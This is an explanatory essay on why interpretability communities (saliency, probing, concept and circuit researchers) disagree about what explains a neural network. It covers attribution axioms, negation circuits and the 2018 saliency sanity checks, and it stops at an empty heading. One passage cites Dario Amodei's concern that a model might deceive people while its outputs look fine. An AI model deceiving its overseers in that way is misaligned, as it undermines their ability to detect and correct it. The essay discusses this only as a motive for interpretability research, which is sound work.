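# Why interpretability communities disagree about what counts as having explained a model

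## What there is to explain in a neural network, and four kinds of answer

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to find out what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. It is needed because training sets a model's millions or billions of numbers automatically, and nobody writes down the method the finished model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Several research communities try to recover the model's method, or at least some useful fact about it. They often study the same models but disagree about what a successful explanation would look like.

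### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation. Text or an image goes in as numbers, the numbers pass through a series of stages called layers, and other numbers come out. Weights are numbers learned during training and then kept the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input. For example, the network uses the same weights to process "The film was good" and "The film was awful", but computes different activations.

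Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still favour because it is small enough to take apart, uses 768 numbers per token. Each position in the text keeps its own vector from the first layer to the last, and every layer adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. In a standard layer, leaving out some rescaling steps:

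*stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output*

Since the layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything components have written to it so far. This makes it convenient to study what a single component contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head assigns percentages to the positions it can draw on, then copies in information from them in those proportions. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. The model converts the final vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

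A researcher with a copy of the model can read every weight, record every activation, change any of them, and repeat the experiment exactly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this researcher to a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move each atom at will. Researchers still lack understanding because they can know each part without knowing what the parts do together. The paper borrows the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. For neural networks, people know essentially everything about the implementation, which is matrix multiplication, but usually very little about the algorithm.

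A complete record of the arithmetic behind one answer would be perfectly accurate, but a reader couldn't use it to predict what the model would do with a slightly different sentence without running the whole calculation again. The individual numbers also have no obvious meaning, because a single unit in a network often responds strongly to several things that people would consider unrelated.

### One sentence, four answers

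Suppose a language model receives "The film was not good", followed by "Review Sentiment:", and correctly gives "Negative" a higher logit than "Positive". Why did the model produce this output?

The sentence is short, but a model can't interpret it by adding up the meanings of its words. "Good" alone suggests the opposite of what the sentence means, and "not" alone suggests no particular meaning because it can attach to any word. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies negation for this reason, since the model has to combine two words into a meaning that neither contributes separately.

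**A score for each word.** A saliency researcher would give an attribution, which assigns each part of the input a number measuring its contribution to the output. Suppose the model's margin in favor of "Negative" is 3 points larger than it is on a blank input. An attribution might give 4 points to "not", −1.5 to "good" and 0.5 to the rest, showing that the label depends mainly on "not". These figures are made up, but some methods do guarantee that the scores add up to the total in this way.

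The scores don't show whether "not" reversed the meaning of "good" or the model simply treats "not" as negative on its own. The difference matters when the sentence changes. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, gave "this movie was not bad" to two sentiment classifiers. DistilBERT, a small pre-trained transformer, labelled it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a simpler network trained from scratch labelled it negative with 97.6% confidence. The two models treated word pairs differently. In the transformer, "not" and "bad" together pushed the prediction towards positive, while the simpler network mostly picked up negative pairs such as "movie" with "bad".

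They also built a network for which single scores fail completely. Its output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on, and low when both are off or both are on. A standard attribution method assigns identical scores in the two low-output cases, even though nothing happens when both inputs are off and two effects cancel when both are on.

Saliency researchers have responded by scoring pairs of words too. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) treats negation as something that should appear as an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) measures such interactions by taking the score of a whole phrase, such as "isn't a bad film", and subtracting the scores of its two parts. This fixes much of the problem, but it still doesn't explain where inside the network the two words interact or what the network does with them there.

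**A probe that reads sentiment at a middle layer.** A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a property from a model's activations. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) recorded GPT-2 Small's activations at the adjectives in simple made-up film reviews and looked for the direction in activation space that best separates positive adjectives from negative ones. They used five methods to find this direction, one of which was training a probe.

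They then followed the reading through the layers for 27 negated words, in sentences like "You never fail." At the first layer, "fail" read as negative. By the tenth, the reading had flipped in all 27 cases with the probe's direction, and in 78% with the least successful of the five directions. So in the film sentence, a probe at "good" would probably read positive early on and negative some layers later, a change inside the model that a list of word scores doesn't show.

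Tigges and colleagues did not establish how the flip happens, though they suspected that the MLPs play a large part. A probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds, because information can be present in the activations without affecting the label.

Concept researchers start from terms that people already use, such as "negation", and measure how much they matter to a model's output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method in which the user defines a concept by collecting examples of it, here sentences with a negation in them, along with random sentences for contrast. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart by their activations yields a direction for the concept. The result is the share of inputs in a class whose score for that class would rise if their activations moved slightly in that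 direction. A result of 0.8 would mean that a small move towards negation raises the "Negative" score for 80% of the negative reviews.

Kim and colleagues worked with images, and *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) applies their method to text to test whether a toxicity classifier has learned to count negative sentiment as toxic. The answer is short, and a reader needs no knowledge of neural networks to understand it.

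Kim and colleagues' score doesn't explain the model's output on a single sentence such as "The film was not good". It also counts only the direction of each effect and ignores the size. *CEBaB* (2022), which tests explanations of text classifiers, measures the size instead. The score can also miss negation, because a push towards negation should make "good" more negative and "bad" less so, and negative reviews contain both kinds of sentence. A model that handled negation perfectly could therefore score near 0.5, which Kim and colleagues take to mean no relation between concept and class.

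A circuit researcher would name the components that carry "not" through to the model's output, and the order in which they act. Zhou and colleagues have come closest to doing this for the film sentence, although they had the models continue prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" instead of giving a sentiment label. They studied two open models, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral.

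In Zhou and colleagues' account, early attention copies information about "not" to the position of the word it negates, where a simple classifier can detect it almost perfectly by layer 4. Attention in the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama, then carries a combined representation to the final position. For "not a gas", that representation favours the word "solid". Later MLPs turn it into higher scores for suitable answers. The middle layers also suppress words related to the negated term, but they found this less often, in over 30% of examples compared with over 80% for building a new meaning. If the film sentence works the same way, attention would copy information about "not" to the position of "good". The two would combine there or soon after into something like "bad", which attention would then carry to the position where the model chooses a label.

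A chain can be correct and still not determine the model's output, because other chains also affect it. Given two candidate answers to the negated prompts, Llama preferred the right one only 50.5% of the time, even though adding the negation had shifted its preference in the right direction in 97.4% of cases. Attention in later layers was promoting the answer to the prompt without "not", and disabling it raised accuracy to 67.8%. The account also covers only explicit markers of negation like "not" and "cannot", and leaves out "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody".

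### Observing and intervening

Researchers get this evidence by observing a model or intervening on it, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) sorts methods by this distinction. Observation means recording activations, weights or gradients and looking for patterns. Intervention means changing something and seeing what happens. Researchers can remove a component's contribution (ablation) or replace an activation with one from another input (patching). To patch an attention head, for example, a researcher could run the model on "The film was very good", store the head's output, insert it at the same place during a run on "The film was not good", and check whether the label changes.

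A probe can find a direction that predicts sentiment well but has only a limited effect on the model's output. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of real film-review phrases with opposite sentiment and swapped their activations along a single direction in one layer of Pythia-1.4b, an open research model. Swapping along the probe's direction reversed the model's sentiment label 16.8% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a direction trained specifically to change the output and 0.6% for a random direction.

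In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claim to turn the distinction into a rule that evidence for one level never justifies a claim at the next. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, but the rule applies equally to sentiment. If activations at some layer predict the label, a researcher may say that sentiment is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer might be feeding both the activations and the label. If replacing those activations changes the label, the researcher may say that intervening there has an effect under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* mechanism. The most demanding claim is that, in one particular run, a different activation would have produced "Positive", and evidence for that covers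 only the sentence used in that run.

The line between methods that supply causal evidence and those that don't is not always clear. Many word scores, and the concept score, come from derivatives, which give the effect of a vanishingly small change without anyone making that change. Kim and colleagues describe their concept-scoring method as a kind of perturbation, but Barez and colleagues put it among the methods that generally supply no causal evidence.

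### One prediction or a general behaviour

Researchers distinguish local explanations, which answer questions like "Why did the model call this review negative?", from global ones, which answer questions like "How does the model handle negation?" A list of scores for the words in that review is local. Kim and colleagues object to saliency maps partly because they are local, so a person has to go through them one by one to reach any conclusion about a whole class. Circuit research includes both kinds of explanation, since some researchers trace a single input through the network while others look for the components that reproduce a behaviour across a whole set of prompts.

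An explanation tested on one set of prompts may not hold on another. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traced GPT-2 Small's response to negation to a few attention heads, mostly in layers 4 to 6. Removing these heads weakened the response on the paper's own template sentences, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", but slightly strengthened it on an outside collection of 360 sentence pairs. Al Mofael and colleagues conclude that the same circuit operates on both sets and that the wording determines whether it strengthens or weakens the response. The effect on the outside sentences was small, so it is weak evidence, but the reversal is a reason to specify which sentences are covered when calling these heads the model's negation circuit.

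The four answers about the film sentence could all be true of the same model. A researcher could accept every number in them and still deny that some of them explain anything. Researchers disagree about which answers, if any, explain the model, and about what test an explanation should pass. The test could be that deleting the high-scoring words changes the label, that a small classifier can recover the property, that people recognise the concept, or that the named components still produce the behaviour when the rest of the network is switched off.

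## How the four communities formed and why they stayed apart

The four tests come from groups of researchers who trained in different fields and wrote for different readers. Saliency and circuit work do share an origin, though, in a 2013 paper by Karen Simonyan and colleagues at Oxford that introduced two methods for studying image classifiers. One generated a picture that a network would score very highly for a class such as "dalmatian", which gave a rough idea of what the network had learned. The other highlighted the pixels in a given photograph that most affected the network's score for a class. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey, who belongs to the circuit community, cites the paper as early mechanistic work. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), the fullest history of how the groups split, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who come from language research, cite it as an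 early saliency method.

### Saliency and the public demand for explanations

The pixel method and its successors became the main way to interpret networks in computer vision, and computer vision dominated machine learning. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, referred to the vision conference CVPR as to any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Saphra and Wiegreffe write that interpretability mostly meant saliency in those years.

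People outside research wanted explanations too. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA announced a funding programme called Explainable AI, intended for people who would have to use AI systems and decide when to trust them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the wider XAI movement as a response to companies and researchers who needed to explain and validate their networks. In the Web of Science database they found two publications on explainable AI from 2017, 22 from 2018 and 1,963 from 2024.

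A list of scores suits this audience. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know whether their income or a missed payment counted against them, and can understand the answer without knowing what a neural network layer is.

In the European Union, people in this position already have some legal right to an explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the CJEU, the EU's highest court, describes a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating. The court ruled that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. According to the CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the rating company must explain the procedure and principles it applied in practice, but it can withhold the algorithm from the customer.

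*Article 86* of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that seriously affect someone and rely on certain high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending law came into force six days before that date and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the rules on systems in that annex. The timeline doesn't mention Article 86, so it doesn't show whether the right to an explanation was also delayed.

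The ruling and Article 86 both concern a single decision and the person it affects. That person needs grounds for disputing a refusal, which a diagram of attention heads would not supply. The law has therefore given XAI researchers an audience, but Article 86 sets no test for whether an explanation is accurate.

### Probes and concepts

From about 2016, language researchers studied the more academic question of whether networks trained on text had learned linguistic structure, such as which verb goes with which noun. Many of them struggled to find an audience until 2018, when the first BlackboxNLP workshop became one of the most popular at any ACL conference. In 2020, ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference. These researchers sometimes borrowed saliency methods from vision, but mostly they used probes and analyzed attention patterns, the geometry of activations and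 single neurons. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the circuit community uses all of these methods today.

Language researchers had also started arguing about their own methods. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so some of them began to intervene on the structures their probes had found.

Concept-based work came from vision research and from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Kim, Wattenberg and their colleagues at Google designed their concept score for people with no training in machine learning. Kim also co-wrote the 2018 sanity-checks paper, which showed that some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. So concept researchers, like circuit researchers two years later, were partly reacting against saliency.

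The communities were not yet sharply divided at this stage. Wikipedia's *Mechanistic interpretability* says early mechanistic work on vision models combined feature visualization, attribution and methods from human-computer interaction.

### The word "mechanistic"

Chris Olah, who had studied vision models at Google and then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in March 2020 in a series of online articles about circuits. The first article set out to explain neurons through the weights that connect them. Olah has since confirmed that he chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish this work from saliency, which many researchers had begun to distrust.

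Olah, Dario Amodei and others then left OpenAI to found the AI company Anthropic. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that they made interpretability central to the company and turned that work to language models in 2021. That year, Anthropic researchers compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this was new in computer vision, but they argue that in language, apart from some findings, it continued an existing community's work. Earlier researchers had described single attention heads that behaved predictably. Anthropic's 2022 work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, and it excited language researchers as well.

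The newcomers differed mainly in background. Many came from outside language research, or outside machine learning altogether. They joined because they believed advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding models would reduce the danger. Since 2021 many have entered through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops.

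As the community grew, people began to use its name in more ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses. The table applies them to three of the methods for explaining the film review.

| Use of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Scores for each word | Sentiment probe | Circuit tested by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network | No | No | Yes |
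| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | Depends on the researcher | Depends on the researcher | Depends on the researcher |
| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some researchers want a stricter technical definition that would require a complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude the work on induction heads, which covers only part of that path and doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeated pattern.

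The broad technical use was probably inevitable, since nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first looking inside it. The cultural uses are stranger, because whether an experiment counts as mechanistic can depend on who runs it. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading circuit researcher, avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, even though ROME relies on patching and he credited the ROME paper with introducing it.

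### The evidence for a split

In slides for a talk about their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first self-described mechanistic work at an academic conference to 2023. They also say that circuit researchers rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations.

The communities also had different sources of funding. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have granted millions of dollars for mechanistic research. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this gave language researchers a reason to adopt the "mechanistic" label, since students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

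The sharpest complaint was that circuit researchers kept reinventing existing work. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticised one paper for ignoring about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Another language researcher, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was the time of year for reinventing probing.

The history of patching supports the complaint. Nanda's guide credited it to a 2022 paper, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Sharkey, a circuit researcher, says much the same about neuroscience. Circuit researchers had to rethink their approach when they found that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Neuroscientists had known about such neurons for years, perhaps since 1998, and called the phenomenon "mixed selectivity". The circuit researchers' eventual remedy was to learn a large dictionary of units,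 only a few of which are active at once. This also has a precedent in neuroscience, from 1996.

Much of the evidence for a cultural split is testimony. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote social media posts, mostly by language researchers. They also assign papers to a community according to the authors' networks and backgrounds, so it is less surprising that the two communities have separate networks. A count of who cites whom would be a fairer test of whether circuit researchers ignored earlier work, but they don't give one. Their figure from ICML 2020 compares vision with language, which is a different divide.

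Kowalska and Kwaśnicka counted publications in the Web of Science. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024, compared with 1,963 on explainable AI. These counts only measure use of the label in indexed publications. The database leaves out blogs and forums, where much circuit work appeared, and the search misses papers that do similar work under another name.

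### The circuit community's side

Circuit researchers have their own complaints about academia. Amodei writes that mechanistic work sometimes meets "substantial cultural resistance" there, and mentions reports that ICML rejected a very popular workshop on the subject for reasons that looked like a pretext. Amodei runs a company with a large interpretability team and qualifies the story with "if true", so it is weak evidence of a general pattern. The subject wasn't shut out for long, since ICML hosted mechanistic interpretability workshops in 2024 and 2026, and NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, hosted one in 2025.

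Sharkey says that in the early years some deep learning researchers doubted that networks contained any interesting structure, and that the field later had to fight "political battles" with other parts of machine learning to win recognition.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also concede that ACL's preprint policy discouraged circuit researchers from submitting until ACL changed it. They acknowledge that many language researchers didn't know a second community existed, and that circuit researchers may have taken the language researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

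Circuit researchers were isolated partly by choice. Some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing, fearing that the results would help others build dangerous systems. Academic reviewers received little self-described mechanistic work before 2023, so the charge that academia ignored the field fits the period from 2023 onward better than the years before.

### How far purpose explains the standards

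Amodei wants to be able to catch a model that deceives people, and argues that watching its behaviour can't settle whether it is deceptive, just as asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists isn't much use. Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, including ones nobody was looking for. A researcher with this aim has good reason to reject word scores, because they describe one output at a time and a deceptive model's outputs may look fine. The aim also helps to explain the field's ambition. Amodei writes that people had long tried to explain particular things networks do, but Olah was unusual in seriously trying to understand everything they do.

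The other standards fit their audiences about as well. Loan applicants need to know what counted against them, linguists want to know whether a model has learned grammar, and users of a toxicity filter want an answer in words they already know.

Purpose doesn't explain everything, though. Language researchers were using interventions to check probes by 2018 because of the weaknesses of probing, which suggests that the demand for causal evidence didn't come from concern with safety. Circuit researchers, meanwhile, have taken up gradient-based attribution, which belongs to the family of methods Olah wanted to get away from. The communities' motives also overlap more than their reputations suggest. Saphra and Wiegreffe find social responsibility, curiosity and a wish for better tools among both language and circuit researchers, and concern about catastrophe in only part of the circuit community.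 Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who draw on Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, go further and say that both groups shared the goal of AI safety, but that doesn't fit the language researchers' field, which began with questions about grammar.

Each community's audience and purpose therefore explain fairly well which question it asks and how much detail it wants, but much less well what it accepts as evidence. That seems to depend more on which methods had recently failed when its members used them.

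### Whether the circuit field has a paradigm

Circuit researchers also disagree among themselves about whether they have any settled standards. They usually ask whether their field has a paradigm, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's term for a shared set of concepts, methods, and standards for what counts as a contribution. Kuhn thought that before a field has a paradigm, its researchers mostly gather facts at random.

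Tan (2024), in *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, argues that the circuit field may not have good enough concepts to make sense of its experimental results. Tan's example is a microprocessor. Engineers understand the chip completely, but disabling its parts one at a time, much as circuit researchers do with a network, doesn't reveal how it works.

Sharkey replies that the field has always had a paradigm, inherited from neuroscience. Researchers in both fields assume that networks represent things and that many neurons can share in a representation. They look for the inputs that excite a neuron most, and they damage or stimulate parts of the system to see what happens. They also accept the same kind of result. Neuroscientists reported a neuron that responds to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and circuit researchers found one that responds to Donald Trump.

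Sharkey divides the field's history into two "waves", each with its own standard. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers only had to show that a network contained some interpretable structure, because sceptics doubted that there was any. The second began in 2022, when researchers moved from single neurons to directions in activation space, but showing that a unit seemed to stand for one clear concept still counted as a contribution. By 2025 unsolved problems had accumulated, including the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature", and Sharkey thought the field had entered a crisis.

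Tan and Sharkey disagree less than their titles suggest. Sharkey is unhappy with the inherited paradigm, which hasn't helped neuroscientists much in understanding brains, and grants that the circuit field may well be pre-paradigmatic as a branch of machine learning. On both accounts, the field has a weak standard for explanation. A researcher can find a unit that responds to one recognisable thing and still not know what the network uses it for, and Tan's microprocessor example suggests that disabling the unit may not be enough to find out.

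One of Kuhn's signs of a crisis is that scientists turn to philosophy. In the same month as Sharkey's post, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, by a group of philosophers and computer scientists (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), called for a lasting partnership to clarify the field's concepts and examine its assumptions.

### Shared workshops and remaining borders

By 2025 members of the different communities were working together more often. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, safety nonprofits and several universities, including Martin Wattenberg, who helped invent the concept-scoring method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open contest to compare methods for finding circuits and causal variables in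 language models. Belinkov, who had complained two years earlier that such work ignored the literature, helped organise the contest at BlackboxNLP, a workshop he had co-founded.

The circuit community's events have widened as well. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), held at NeurIPS, invited any paper that helps researchers use a network's internal states to understand it. That is close to the broad technical sense of "mechanistic" and includes work on probes. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that it drew over 600 people. They planned the 2026 edition around a newer disagreement between "ambitious" researchers, who still hope to reverse-engineer networks, and "pragmatic" ones, who would settle for whatever helps with a practical problem. Meanwhile, BlackboxNLP (2026) added a special track on whether interpretability results are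 reliable and reproducible.

Some researchers still want to separate mechanistic interpretability firmly from other interpretability work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reserve the word "mechanistic" for falsifiable explanations that are about the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it and trace causes step by step. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, excludes "purely surface-level explanations" and methods that only alter a model's inputs and observe its outputs. Yet it includes steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, even though these can work without anyone knowing the mechanism.

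Barez and colleagues keep the distinction but attach less prestige to it. In their November 2026 survey, they credit probes, attribution and concept-based methods to other research communities, and accept that these methods can sometimes replace mechanistic analysis altogether.

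## Saliency methods: an explanation says which inputs mattered

This section uses "feature" as saliency researchers do, to mean a part of the input that they score, such as an applicant's income, a word in a review or a pixel in a photograph.

The best argument for explaining models this way is that when a bank refuses someone a loan, they can see what drove the decision and check the facts behind it. The bank can also leave out things the applicant can't change. Every score compares the applicant with a reference case, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest choosing a reference applicant of the same age. Age then scores zero, and the explanation covers only facts the applicant could change, such as not having a high school diploma.

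The scores need some justification, since nobody knows the right ones in advance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered judging methods by experiment. Scrambling the highest-scoring pixels, for example, might lower the model's confidence only because the model has never seen such a strange image. They could think of no experiment that would separate a bad method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. So they started from axioms, properties that any fair set of scores should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them. Economists had already used axioms on the very similar problem of dividing the cost of a shared project among its users.

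### Four ways to compute a score

In the formulas below, *f* is the model's output for the class of interest, *x* is the input, and *x′* is the baseline, a reference input in which the features count as absent. For image models, the baseline is often a black image.

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when feature *i* changes by a tiny amount:

*gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ*

The pixel method in Simonyan's 2013 paper is based on the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. The gradient can be zero for a feature that mattered a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example of a model with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for any larger input. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

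Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's value:

*gradient × inputᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ*

In a linear model this is exactly what the feature adds to the output. It is still zero wherever the gradient is zero.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, gets round this by adding up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

*IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα*

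In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations give a good enough approximation of the integral.

The Shapley value comes from game theory. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their real values one at a time, in some order. Each feature gets the change in output that occurs on its turn. Its Shapley value is the average of those changes over every possible order:

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

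The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and *n* is the number of features. In the version that Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, *v(S)* is the output when the features in *S* have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. The number of orders grows so quickly with *n* that, for large inputs, researchers can only sample them.

Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both satisfy an axiom called completeness:

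*sum of the scores = f(x) − f(x′)*

If the model rates the applicant 0.3 below the reference applicant, the scores add up to −0.3. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this property gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Both methods also give zero to any feature the model ignores, and equal scores to features that have the same values and play interchangeable roles (symmetry). If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity).

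### One function, several answers

The function *f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂²* outputs 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so a complete set of scores must add up to 1.

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line of points (α, α), with α going from 0 to 1. On this line, the gradient for *x₁* is *x₂²* = α², which integrates to 1/3. The gradient for *x₂* is *2x₁x₂* = 2α², which integrates to 2/3.

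To compute Shapley values, we switch on the two features in each of the two possible orders. Switching on either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so whichever feature comes second gets credit for the full increase to 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so its average credit is 1/2.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 |
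| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Baseline Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients in effect treats the function as a product of three factors, *x₁ · x₂ · x₂*, and gives each factor equal credit. Baseline Shapley splits the credit equally between the two features, since neither has any effect without the other. Both ways of sharing credit seem reasonable to me, though the Shapley answer depends on the data layout. If *x₂* were stored in two identical columns and the model multiplied all three columns together, each column would get 1/3, so *x₂* would get 2/3 in total.

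Both methods satisfy all the axioms above, but Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many others do too when features can vary continuously, so singling one out takes further axioms. Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. For *(x₁ + x₂)³* at (5, 1), it gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Baseline Shapley satisfies monotonicity, which means that if raising a feature never lowers the output, then raising it never lowers that feature's score. A lender might reasonably care more about monotonicity, and *Explaining Risks* (2025), which applies attribution to financial models, uses Baseline Shapley and stresses monotonicity's importance in finance. But the axioms don't determine which of the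 two properties should take priority.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) contributed a lot to the idea that such conditions leave only one answer. The paper introduced SHAP, a popular family of methods for estimating Shapley values, and includes a theorem that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample, a method that uses a single fixed order of features and gives all the credit for *x₁ · x₂ · x₃* to the last one. Adding a symmetry condition repairs the theorem, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) contains a proof along those lines.

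Even the repaired theorem doesn't settle what it means for a feature to be absent. One version of SHAP averages over the values that missing features tend to take alongside the known ones, so a feature the model never uses can get a large score because it is correlated with one the model does use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten features, and this version still gave non-zero scores to those seven. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the scores should describe the model or the data.

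Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and want researchers to report their baseline, path and definition of absence along with the scores. Readers would then at least know what the scores measure, but reporting these choices wouldn't make the scores useful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, warn that satisfying the axioms may not be enough to make them useful either.

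### The 2018 sanity checks

Most people first encountered saliency methods through images. A saliency map of a bird photograph highlights the bird, so it is natural to conclude that the network based its output on the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether the map would look different if the network had learned nothing.

In their first test, they replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, with random numbers. They started at the output and worked back through 17 blocks until no learned weights remained. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others unchanged. At each stage they compared the new saliency map with the original. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

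In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A network trained on shuffled labels can do no better than guess on new images. In their example, an explanation that stays the same when medical scans are given random diagnoses can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

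The plain gradient passed both tests because its maps changed substantially. GradCAM also passed. It uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarser map. Guided backpropagation failed. It produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, but its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They did change when the labels were shuffled, but they still highlighted most of the digit. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed.

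With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, so when the researchers took account of sign, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are noise.

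Adebayo and colleagues then compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Someone shown the edges of a bird could easily take them as evidence that the network recognises birds by their outline.

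These tests can show that a method is faulty, but not that it is correct. A map that changes when the weights change depends on the model in some way, but it could still be wrong about which pixels mattered.

### Replies to the sanity checks

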